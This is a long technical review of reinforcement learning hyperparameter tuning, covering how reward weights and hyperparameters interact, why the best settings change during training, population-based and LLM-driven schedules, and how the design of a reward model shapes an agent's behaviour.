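Many tasks have a simple goal that gives too little guidance during training, so developers add rewards for progress and penalties for unwanted movements, each with a weight. This is called reward shaping, and the weights can interact with the hyperparameters.

In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues mapped how hyperparameters and reward weights interact for PPO on LunarLander, in which a simulated probe has to land quickly. They paired the discount factor, λ and the learning rate with the reward weights for distance, speed and tilt. They tested every combination of 100 values per setting with ten seeds, which took 100,000 runs per pair, and scored the agents by landing time instead of the shaped reward. The best distance weight depended strongly on the hyperparameters, and the best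 speed weight less so. The best tilt weight was nearly always close to zero.

The researchers then used DEHB to tune the reward weights, the hyperparameters or both, with the same budget for each search. They repeated every search five times and trained ten new agents with each result. These are some of the median scores:

| Task and algorithm | Neither tuned | Reward weights | Hyperparameters | Both |
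|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wiping a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

Hyperparameters and reward weights interact if the gain from tuning them together differs from the sum of the gains from tuning each alone. On Humanoid with PPO, the separate gains were 268 and 630, which would bring the score to 5,094 if they simply added. Joint tuning reached 5,433, so the two kinds of settings seem to have reinforced each other. With SAC, adding the separate gains would give a score of 6,892, but joint tuning reached only 6,033, so the gains partly overlapped. On LunarLander, tuning the reward weights alone slowed landing, but tuning them with the hyperparameters gave the fastest landing. These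 comparisons are rough because each score comes from only five searches.

Joint tuning needed little extra computation. In most SAC experiments, it matched the best separate search after about a third of the budget, despite having more settings to search. It could also make behaviour more consistent. When Dierkes and colleagues added a penalty for variation between episodes, the SAC humanoid's typical variation fell from 12% of its average score to 1%, without lowering the average. They did not test tuning the hyperparameters first and the reward weights afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on tuning them together.

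### Evidence that a few settings are enough

Large benchmarks suggest that most interactions are weak. Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024), in *ARLBench*, trained DQN, PPO and SAC on up to 21 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. For each algorithm and environment they spread 256 configurations evenly over 10 to 13 settings and ran each with ten seeds. This came to more than 100,000 runs and about 32,600 hours of graphics-processor time. A functional ANOVA then gave these averages per environment:

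| Algorithm | Settings with a share of at least 5% | Interactions with a share of at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| DQN | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| SAC | 1.9 | 1.0 |

A few settings usually accounted for most of the identifiable variation, though not the same few in every environment. Wever and colleagues found something similar in four benchmarks outside reinforcement learning, where effects involving more than three settings added little.

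However, ARLBench could not have found some of the interactions described above. To save computation, it fixed PPO's number of passes, so it could not detect an interaction between that setting and the clip range. It varied the batch size only from half to twice its usual value, but the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.1, which makes the effects of other settings look small by comparison. The 5% threshold can also hide interactions that are large in total. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and if each pair explained 1% of the variance, together they would explain 45%, but none would appear in the table.

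Similar settings sometimes produced very different returns. For DQN on CartPole, a basic balancing task, some configurations with high returns differed only slightly from others that almost failed. Becktepe and colleagues suggest that this may be why a sophisticated search method did little better than random search on many tasks.

*Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) used functional ANOVA to measure the importance of settings in seven tasks from the video game Doom, and the same two settings accounted for 67% to 84% of the total. This seems to be even stronger support for tuning only a few settings, but the shares of the individual settings add up to about 100%, so the analysis either found no interactions or left them out. Two other measures of importance also disagreed with functional ANOVA on most tasks.

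### Designs that can detect interactions

The cost of finding interactions depends on how many settings could be involved. For ten settings with five values each, the main options are:

| Design | Configurations | Interactions it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Change one setting at a time | 41 | none |
| Sample all settings together and fit a model | a few hundred | strong ones, mostly between pairs |
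| Test every pair, with the rest at their defaults | 761 | all pairs, but only near the defaults |
| Combine two values of every setting | 1,024 | any, but only for those two values |
| Combine all five values of every setting | 9,765,625 | any |

Each configuration also needs several seeds, and measuring an interaction in a two-by-two table takes more seeds than comparing two configurations because the estimate includes the noise in four averages instead of two. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 and each configuration has five seeds, the standard error is about 0.032 for the comparison and 0.045 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 0.032 takes ten seeds for each of the four configurations, or 40 runs, compared with 10 runs for the simple comparison.

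Noise can also look like a complicated interaction. If four settings with five values each had no effect, the 625 configurations would differ only by chance. Functional ANOVA applied directly to the full grid would then assign, on average, about 3% of the variance to single settings, 15% to pairs and 82% to combinations of three or four. A large share for high-order interactions is therefore weak evidence that the settings really interact, unless the researchers also estimate the variation between seeds.

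Automatic searches face the same difficulty. Wever and colleagues tracked one over about 6,000 trials. Its internal model identified the most important settings early but needed many more trials to learn the interactions correctly. They also built a search that tunes each setting separately, and it missed the gains that depend on changing settings together. When a mechanism already suggests that two particular settings interact, a small grid needs far fewer runs. Testing every combination of five clip ranges and five numbers of passes, with ten seeds each, takes 250 runs, compared with the 100,000 that Dierkes and colleagues used for each of their detailed maps. The coarse grid would show a broad diagonal of good values, but it could miss sharp boundaries like some of those on LunarLander.

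## Why the best settings change during training

Most of the sweeps described so far record performance at one moment, usually the end of training. The hyperparameter landscape, which is performance as a function of the configuration at a given moment, can change during a run. If the best settings change too, any fixed configuration is a compromise, and a developer may do better by adjusting the settings during training.

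### Moving data and moving targets

An agent collects different data as its policy changes, so the best settings can change too. For example, a simulated robot that has not yet learned to walk collects data almost entirely about falling. Once it can walk, it rarely falls, and the rate of random actions that helped it discover how to walk now mostly makes it stumble.

The network's targets also move, because algorithms such as DQN and SAC compute them partly from the network's own estimates. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network's estimates start at 0. The target for a typical situation is then 1. Once the network predicts 1, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, then 2.97. Even if the data stay the same, it keeps rising, towards 100 if the agent never drops the pole. A large learning rate helps the network keep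 up with the targets at first, but near the end it mainly adds noise to estimates that are almost right.

Better estimates change the agent's policy, and the new policy collects new data, which changes the estimates again. An offline agent has a fixed dataset but often still learns from its own estimates, so offline experiments help to separate the effects of changing estimates from those of changing data.

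### The landscape phase by phase

Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, measured how the landscape changes. They trained DQN to balance a pole (CartPole), SAC to make a one-legged robot hop (Hopper) and PPO to make a two-legged robot walk (Bipedal Walker). For each algorithm they varied the learning rate, the discount factor and one other setting: the final exploration rate for DQN, λ for PPO, and for SAC the speed at which a slow-moving copy of the value network, used to compute the targets, follows the original. They divided training into three phases, or four for SAC, and proceeded as follows:

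1. They spread 128 configurations evenly over the ranges of the three settings.
2. They trained each configuration with five seeds to the end of the phase and tested the agents. These results form the landscape for that phase.
3. They saved a copy of every agent, then continued all the runs to the end of training with the same settings.
4. They found the configuration with the best final results, and its best seed, and went back to the copy of that agent saved at the end of the phase.
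5. They started every configuration in the next phase from that copy.

Because all configurations begin a phase with the same network, differences within the phase cannot come from what earlier settings did to it.

The effect of the settings on performance changed considerably during training. PPO had one region of good settings, which moved from phase to phase. In the last phase for DQN, the discount factor mattered far more than the learning rate, which had little effect, and the best results came from discount factors near 0.984. The pattern was steadier for SAC, whose best discount factors stayed above about 0.984 throughout, although more learning rates became nearly as good as the best one towards the end.

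Mohan and colleagues also tested whether the results of a single configuration clustered around one level or several. They call a configuration multimodal if it has several clusters, for example because some agents learn to walk and others only to stand.

| Algorithm | Multi-peaked, first phase | Multi-peaked, last phase | Single-peaked, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 41% | 60% | 16% |
| SAC | 49% | 61% | 8% |
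| PPO | 67% | 80% | 9% |

The test could not classify most of the remaining configurations. Multi-peaked results make a moving landscape harder to follow, because the average for a configuration may describe none of its agents. But five agents are few for judging the shape of a distribution, even if each is tested many times, so the exact shares are uncertain. A landscape can also have several peaks in the sense that separate regions of settings do well. Becktepe and colleagues found some landscapes like that in ARLBench, and others with a single peak and almost no interactions between settings.

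The study also tested each algorithm on only one small task, so SAC's steadiness could be a property of Hopper. It covered only three settings, though these algorithms have a dozen or more. Each phase continued from a single, greedily chosen checkpoint, and a different choice might have led to a different landscape. A changing landscape suggests that a schedule could beat the best fixed configuration, but does not prove it.

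### What still moves when the data are fixed

*When Are RL Hyperparameters Benign?* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) applied a similar procedure to four algorithms for training offline agents to reach goals. GCIQL and GCIVL learn values partly from their own estimates, so their targets move as those estimates change. CRL learns to distinguish states that followed an action from random states, and QRL learns distances between states, so neither has targets that move in this way. All four then produce a policy by imitating the actions in the dataset, with more weight on those that look advantageous. The experiments varied the learning rate and the strength of this weighting across 64 configurations, five seeds and four phases.

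They measured how forgiving an algorithm is by its near-best share, the fraction of configurations that score at least 90% as much as the best one:

near-best share = (number of configurations with f ≥ 0.9 · max f) / (number of configurations)

Here f is a configuration's score in the phase. On AntMaze-M, where a four-legged robot walks through a medium-sized maze, the final near-best share was 0.66 for CRL, 0.59 for QRL and 0.03 for GCIQL. A developer who picked a configuration at random would thus have a good chance of a near-best result with CRL or QRL, but not with GCIQL, where only two of the 64 configurations came close to the best.

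This looks like evidence that moving targets make an algorithm hard to tune. But the ranking reversed on tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. These are the success rates of each algorithm's best configuration in the maze and on Cube, in which the arm moves a cube:

| Algorithm | Learns from its own estimates | AntMaze-M | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | no | 85% | 28% |
| QRL | no | 87% | 18% |
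| GCIVL | yes | 74% | 91% |
| GCIQL | yes | 70% | 77% |

On Cube, GCIVL was also easy to tune, with a near-best share of 0.56, and 88% of its configurations succeeded at least a quarter of the time, while none of QRL's did. GCIQL and GCIVL also did well on Scene, which involves several objects, while QRL did poorly. The near-best share compares an algorithm only with itself, so it has to be read together with the success rate. If every configuration succeeded 18% of the time, the share would be 1.

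The best configurations still changed during training, even though the data stayed the same. Typically, one to three of the seven best configurations in one phase were also among the seven best in the next, compared with slightly less than one expected by chance. In the large maze, the overlap was no greater than chance. Yet the rank correlation between adjacent phases, over all 64 configurations, averaged 0.50 to 0.59, so poor configurations tended to stay poor even as the best ones changed. Some of this turnover must be noise, because when 42 of 64 configurations are almost equally good, as for CRL in the medium maze, a few lucky seeds can decide which seven rank highest.

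An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, tested the effect of changing data directly. In one condition, the mixture of expert and exploratory data stayed the same. In the other, it improved from purely exploratory to purely expert over four phases. The researchers expressed each configuration's score as a fraction of the best score in the phase and measured how much this fraction changed on average:

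| Change of phase | Constant data | Improving data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Most of the change in the best settings came early and occurred even when the data stayed constant. Data that improved over time made the change larger and longer-lasting. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also reaches new situations as it improves. This experiment did not reproduce that, so changing data may matter more in ordinary reinforcement learning.

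### What a carried-forward checkpoint measures

Töpperwien and colleagues also checked whether restarting every configuration from a good checkpoint affects the result. Using three seeds, they trained GCIQL and QRL on AntMaze-M without interruption and compared the landscapes with those from the restarted runs at the same points in training. In the first phase, the configurations ranked almost identically under both procedures. After that, the rankings for GCIQL no longer agreed, with a correlation of about −0.2, while those for QRL agreed moderately.

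GCIQL's best learning rate stayed near 0.0003 in the uninterrupted runs but fell to about 0.000003 with the carried-forward checkpoint, probably because a tiny learning rate preserves a network that is already good, while an untrained network learns almost nothing with it. Carrying a checkpoint forward shows which settings a developer should switch to now, whereas uninterrupted training shows which fixed settings are best for a run of a given length. The changes that Mohan and colleagues found are evidence about switching, and the best fixed settings may change much less.

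Starting from a good checkpoint also made both algorithms look less sensitive to their settings. QRL's near-best share was 0.36 with the checkpoint and 0.14 without it. GCIQL's share was lower than QRL's either way, so the checkpoint did not change how the two algorithms ranked.

In the February version, the researchers had also proposed a cause for the difference between algorithms. They compared QRL with HIQL, another algorithm that learns from its own estimates, and found that HIQL's best region was narrower and moved more. HIQL's updates for different goals also pulled the network in opposing directions more often. The researchers suggested that learning from estimates causes these conflicts, which leave fewer settings that work, but acknowledged that the two algorithms differ in other ways.

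The current version includes an experiment that changes only how much an algorithm relies on its estimates. Each target normally combines one real reward with an estimate of all later rewards, but in this experiment it used three real rewards before the estimate. For GCIQL on AntMaze-M, the near-best share rose from 0.03 to 0.20 and the best success rate from 70% to 79%, as the February explanation predicts. But for GCIVL on Cube, the near-best share fell from 0.56 to 0.09 and the best success rate from 91% to 71%. Changing how the policy is produced could have just as large an effect. With a different method, QRL's near-best share on AntMaze-M fell from 0.59 to 0.02, although the researchers also had to search partly different settings. Learning from estimates can therefore narrow the range of good settings, but this does not explain the results in general.

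### Loss of plasticity

The effect of a setting late in training also depends on how earlier training has changed the network. A network can gradually lose its ability to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists symptoms including neurons that no longer respond to any input, growing weights, and internal features that become too similar. These symptoms do not always occur together.

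Agents with a replay memory are especially at risk if they have a high replay ratio, which is the number of updates per step of new experience. A higher ratio gets more learning out of each step, which is valuable when experience is expensive. But because the memory fills up gradually, the agent draws early steps far more often than late ones. Suppose the memory never gets full, and each update uses B randomly drawn steps. With a replay ratio of R, the expected number of times that the agent has used step t by step T is approximately:

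uses ≈ R · B · ln(T / t)

An agent that trains for a million steps with a replay ratio of 1 and 256 draws per update uses the data from step 1,000 about 1,770 times and the data from step 500,000 about 177 times. At a ratio of 8, it uses the data from step 1,000 about 14,000 times. The early data come from a nearly random policy, and a network that fits them too closely may struggle to learn from better data later.

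*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) named this problem the primacy bias and proposed resetting the last few layers of the network to new random weights at regular intervals, while keeping the replay memory. The agent loses some of what it has learned, then relearns it from a memory that now includes much better data. On the Atari benchmark with 100,000 steps of practice, resets raised the interquartile mean score of SPR, a relative of DQN, from 0.38 to 0.48. The mean rose from 0.58 to 0.91, so scores probably rose far more in a few games than in the rest.

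More recent work supports resets at high replay ratios, though a full reset may not be best. *FIRE* (2026) studied a version of SAC that, without resets, had not benefited from replay ratios above 1. The paper's method of reinitialising the network matched or outperformed a full reset. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) uses theory to identify two causes of plasticity loss and offers a remedy for one of them, the weakening of the gradients that drive learning.

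In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity during training. They trained SAC on three simulated robots for a million steps, with replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8 and varying amounts of noise in the observations or actions. At intervals, they added random offsets to the network's current predictions, briefly trained the network to match the altered values, and recorded the fraction of the error it removed. A fraction near 1 means the network can still learn easily.

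On the two harder tasks with strong noise, plasticity fell most early in training. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on these tasks, and plasticity fell less after each successive reset. The best reset interval may therefore get longer as training goes on. On the easiest task, resets did not help, and agents with more plasticity did slightly worse on average.

In the worst case, a four-legged robot with very noisy observations, SAC's value estimates grew out of control and training never recovered. Plasticity loss was not the main problem here either. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that preventing such runaway estimates matters more for SAC in noisy environments than preventing overfitting to early data. Resets helped with both problems.

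### Schedules and populations

The simplest way to change a setting during training is to follow a schedule fixed in advance. DQN lowers its exploration rate this way, and standard PPO implementations lower the learning rate. Such schedules add little computation, but the developer must guess how quickly the agent will learn. If the exploration rate reaches its minimum before the agent has found the reward, the schedule makes the reward harder to find.

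Population-based training, introduced in 2017, finds a schedule of settings during the run. It trains several agents side by side with different settings and tests them at intervals. The program replaces the weights and settings of poor agents with those of better ones, then changes the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, before training continues. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) argues that this suits reinforcement learning because the settings can adapt as the data changes.

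A population can also do well because unlucky agents are replaced by luckier ones. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* found significant gains even when no settings changed. A good result therefore doesn't by itself show that the population found a good schedule.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, separated the two effects in training language models on logic puzzles. They compared eight separate runs, a population of eight that only copied its better members, and a population of eight that also changed its settings. Each method had the same amount of computing, and the researchers tried it from both a carefully tuned configuration and a poor one. The poor configuration had a higher learning rate, a wider clip range, more passes over each batch and smaller minibatches. These are the accuracies over the last fifth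 of training, where the best member is the one that did best on separate validation puzzles:

| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best member | Poor start, average | Poor start, best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

From the tuned start, changing the settings added nothing to copying. A developer who needed only one model would have gained just 0.1 points over choosing the best of eight separate runs. From the poor start, copying alone recovered 29 points on average, and changing the settings added another 6. Because members of a population copy one another, each population counts as one run, not eight. The small differences could therefore be chance, but the gains from the poor start are much too large for that.

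In the population that started from the tuned configuration, the learning rate rose at first and later fell. The number of answers per puzzle tended to rise late in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that fast, noisy updates are useful at first, and more careful ones become useful when there is less left to learn.

They also tested whether a population's final settings are enough to reproduce its success. On a different set of tasks, they combined these settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. The new models beat the original separate runs but not the population. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) replayed entire schedules instead. This worked about as well as the population for image classification, but less well for reinforcement learning. The paper recommends using population-based training to train a network, rather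 than to find hyperparameters, when training is unstable.

### A language model that adjusts the settings

Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZERO*, replaced random changes to the settings with changes chosen by a language model. The model reads a run's training curves, identifies what is going wrong, and proposes new settings and a saved checkpoint to continue from. Because it can choose any earlier checkpoint, the search forms a tree of partial runs. Another language model checks each run every 15 minutes and stops it if it seems unlikely to beat the best run so far.

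The researchers used the system, LLMZero, to train a language model with 4 billion parameters by GRPO on four tasks in chemistry, biomedical literature, music theory and general science. LLMZero's scores were 9% to 140% higher, in relative terms, than the starting model's and 6% to 15% higher than those from a grid search. The grid search was small, with eight trials that varied only the learning rate and the size of the trainable part of the model. The most direct evidence that changing the settings helped comes from the music task, where accuracy fell from 82.2% to 72.8% when each run had to keep one configuration from start to finish.

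In the best runs on all four tasks, the maximum answer length and the number of answers per question never went down after going up. The learning rate and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, changed direction at least once on every task, and the KL coefficient did so on three. Fang and colleagues suggest that the best balance between exploring and exploiting keeps shifting, so developers should let these settings move both ways.

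Reversals can also come from mistakes. On the music task, validation accuracy was 70.0% after the first stage. The system then lowered the learning rate, doubled the KL coefficient and made several other changes, and accuracy fell to 67.2%. When it reversed the main changes, accuracy rose to 83.0%, and when it tightened the settings again, accuracy reached 87.0%. The learning rate went down, up and down again, but part of that path corrected a bad decision rather than following a change in the best value. Each step changed several settings at once, so the result also does not show which change mattered.

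If the best schedule depended strongly on the course of each run, a schedule found on one task should do badly on another. The researchers tried the music schedule, unchanged, on the other three tasks:

| Task | Fixed configuration | Music schedule | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical literature | 39.0% | 36.2% | 42.6% |
| General science | 53.2% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Chemistry | 33.0% | 41.3% | 40.5% |

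The borrowed schedule did about as well as the adaptive search on two tasks but worse than a fixed configuration on the third. Borrowing a schedule can provide most of the benefit, but a developer cannot tell in advance whether it will. All the tasks used the same starting model and 5,000 training examples, which probably made transfer easier.

### Why short trials can mislead

Search methods such as DEHB save computing time by relying on short trial runs, which works if early results predict later ones. The poor configuration in the puzzle experiment improved the model at first, so a search based on short trials could have selected it, but accuracy later collapsed. Short trials can also make good settings look bad. A small learning rate may start poorly but give the best results in the end, and the value of Adam's ε that Obando-Ceron and colleagues found best in long Atari runs was not the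 best in short ones.

The February version of *When Are RL Hyperparameters Benign?* estimated the loss from choosing a configuration too early by taking the best configuration from one phase and measuring how far it fell short of the best score in later phases. Configurations chosen after the first of four phases fell short by 11% for QRL and 14% for HIQL with constant data, and by 42% and 25% with improving data. Choosing after the second phase reduced the shortfall to between 4% and 18%. Because every phase started from a shared checkpoint, these figures exclude any lasting damage that a bad configuration does to the network.

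Mohan and colleagues continued every run to the end of training before choosing a checkpoint because early scores predict final ones poorly. In the offline experiments, doing so took more computing and gave worse results than choosing at the end of each phase, possibly because an agent's final score under unchanged settings is a poor guide when those settings are about to change. Long trials are therefore safer for testing a fixed configuration, but not necessarily for testing one stage of a schedule.

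Population-based training has the same weakness as short trials, because it copies whichever agents are ahead at the moment. LLMZero's early stopping, which ended 62% of runs before they finished, could also discard slow starters. On the music task, accuracy was 82.2% with early stopping and 82.8% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The search without early stopping used about three and a half times as much computing, so the risk was worth taking on that task. A developer can limit the risk by comparing candidates at several points in training and keeping any that are behind but still improving.

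## How a reward model's construction shapes what the agent learns

In most of the experiments described so far, the task supplied the reward. When developers train a reward model instead, they have to choose a base language model, the judgements to train it on, how to turn those judgements into scores, and how to combine the scores with other rewards.

Researchers can test these choices with little compute by having the reward model score a fixed collection of texts. They can also train an agent with the reward model and examine the agent's writing, which takes far more compute. A flaw that shows up on the fixed texts may never affect an agent, and training can expose flaws that did not show up on those texts.

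### The base model

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The results therefore do not depend on the researchers' choice of answers to test.

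The researchers used 54 prompts, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They then checked how highly the reward models ranked words from lists that psychologists had validated. Some of these words, such as "success" and "skills", concern agency, meaning individual goals and achievement. Others, such as "love" and "friends", concern communion, meaning relationships with other people.

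Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing. These differences were of medium size, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

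The difference already existed in the base models. Pretrained Gemma and Llama models, which had not yet learned from any human preferences, gave these words probabilities that followed the same pattern. Christian and colleagues also compared the two families across their whole shared vocabulary, using this score for each token:

score = ½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Weighting by average probability keeps tokens that neither model would write from getting extreme scores. A token with a probability of 5% under Gemma and 20% under Llama scores about 0.17. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

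The researchers trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, with identical data and settings, to find out how much preference data it takes to reduce the gap. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. They also trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. Larger samples left a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to counter it.

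That figure is not a general threshold, since reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Gemma and the Llama ones after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one from each family, differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs. But their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, and may also preserve its leanings. This evidence all comes from scores for very short answers. Christian and colleagues did not train agents with these reward models, so it is unclear how much the difference would affect an agent's behaviour.

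The base model also affects what a reward model can judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. On its mathematics questions, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are sensitive to the writing style of particular model families. It warns that an agent may receive inflated scores if it shares a base model with its reward model and the reward model favours that base model's style.

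### The preference data

A preference pair records which answer a judge chose but not why. If accurate answers also tend to be longer, the data fit a preference for accuracy and a preference for length equally well. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, identify this as one reason reward models learn shortcuts. Their reward model instead takes a written principle, such as a request to favour concise language, as input along with the answers. Developers can then change the criterion without collecting new data.

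In some common datasets, the preferred answers are longer on average than the rejected ones. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the answers users preferred in a public chatbot comparison averaged 192 words, against 160 for the answers they rejected. In another dataset, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239.

The same researchers measured how few biased examples it takes to change a reward model. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a dataset of about 70,000 pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the other was the same answer without it. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of this kind, where a model indifferent to formatting would choose the formatted answer half the time:

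| Biased pairs added | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists by 20 points. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so chance could explain some of the smaller steps in the table, but not the overall rise.

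A reward model can rely on features such as length and formatting more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such features had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences.

### How length and style reach the agent

Training can turn a slight bias in a reward model into a large change in an agent's behaviour. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used PPO to train a language model as an assistant. After training with three of five reward models, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Only about 8% of the answers in its preference data were lists, and the share was about the same for preferred and rejected answers, so a simple comparison of the two groups would not have predicted the increase.

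Training changed the summaries in different ways depending on the reward. When the reward model had learned from general judgements of quality, summaries became about twice as long and copied more from the source, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out more numbers, which left fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

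Zhang and colleagues traced bias from data to policy using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. A reward model formed the pairs by picking the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. The language model already used bold text and lists often, and training increased both. The increase occurred even when the reward model's data contained no such formatting, so cleaning that data was not enough to prevent it.

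The choice of judge can also affect length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared a model trained by DPO on GPT-4o's preferences with one trained on the rule that the larger model's answer is better. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer.

### The loss

A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula learns by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice:

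loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_preferred))

The last column of this table shows how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart, which is 1 minus the predicted probability:

| Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
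| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly influence its training the most. Correctly ranked pairs still have some influence, so if the judgements are consistent, further training keeps widening the gaps between scores. How long the reward model is trained therefore affects the size of its scores as well as their order.

Developers have usually trained reward models for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues question this practice, because 8 of the 18 best reward models they trained were trained for two passes. Agents trained with the two-pass models did not necessarily do worse either.

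The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so one reward model can score every answer to a prompt much higher than another model does. This does not matter if an algorithm such as GRPO compares answers to the same prompt using one reward model. But if a developer takes the lower of two reward models' scores, a model whose scores are all 100 points higher will have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the loss, based on the square of the sum of the two answers' scores, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

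### The scale and spread of the scores

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. It ignores the size of the scores, which affects the best policy just as it does with an entropy bonus. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of answer y under the reference model, and r(y) is its reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, their scores differ by 0.1 and β is 0.05. The higher-scoring answer becomes e² (about 7) times as likely as the other. If the developer doubles every score, it becomes e⁴ (about 55) times as likely, although the ranking has not changed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that anyone who modifies a reward model report how the modification changes the scale of its scores.

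The spread of scores still matters after developers put different reward models on a common scale. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the scores over answers that the current policy is likely to write. If these answers all get nearly the same score, training changes the policy little, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. This can happen on a common scale because most of the score range may go to answers that the policy almost never writes.

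Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to:

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long, other things being equal. The proof assumes very small learning steps and exact gradients, so the researchers also tested the idea by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

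A strong existing reward model stood in for human judgement and defined the true reward. The researchers trained five new reward models on its preferences, with different shares of pairs written by the policy itself. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the differences between the true scores while keeping their order. These are some of the results from before the policy's training:

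| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

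Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model beat training on the true reward. This advantage did not last, because gains from learned reward models level off sooner and can turn into losses through overoptimisation.

After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation partly reflects the decision to include an accurate model with low variance, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

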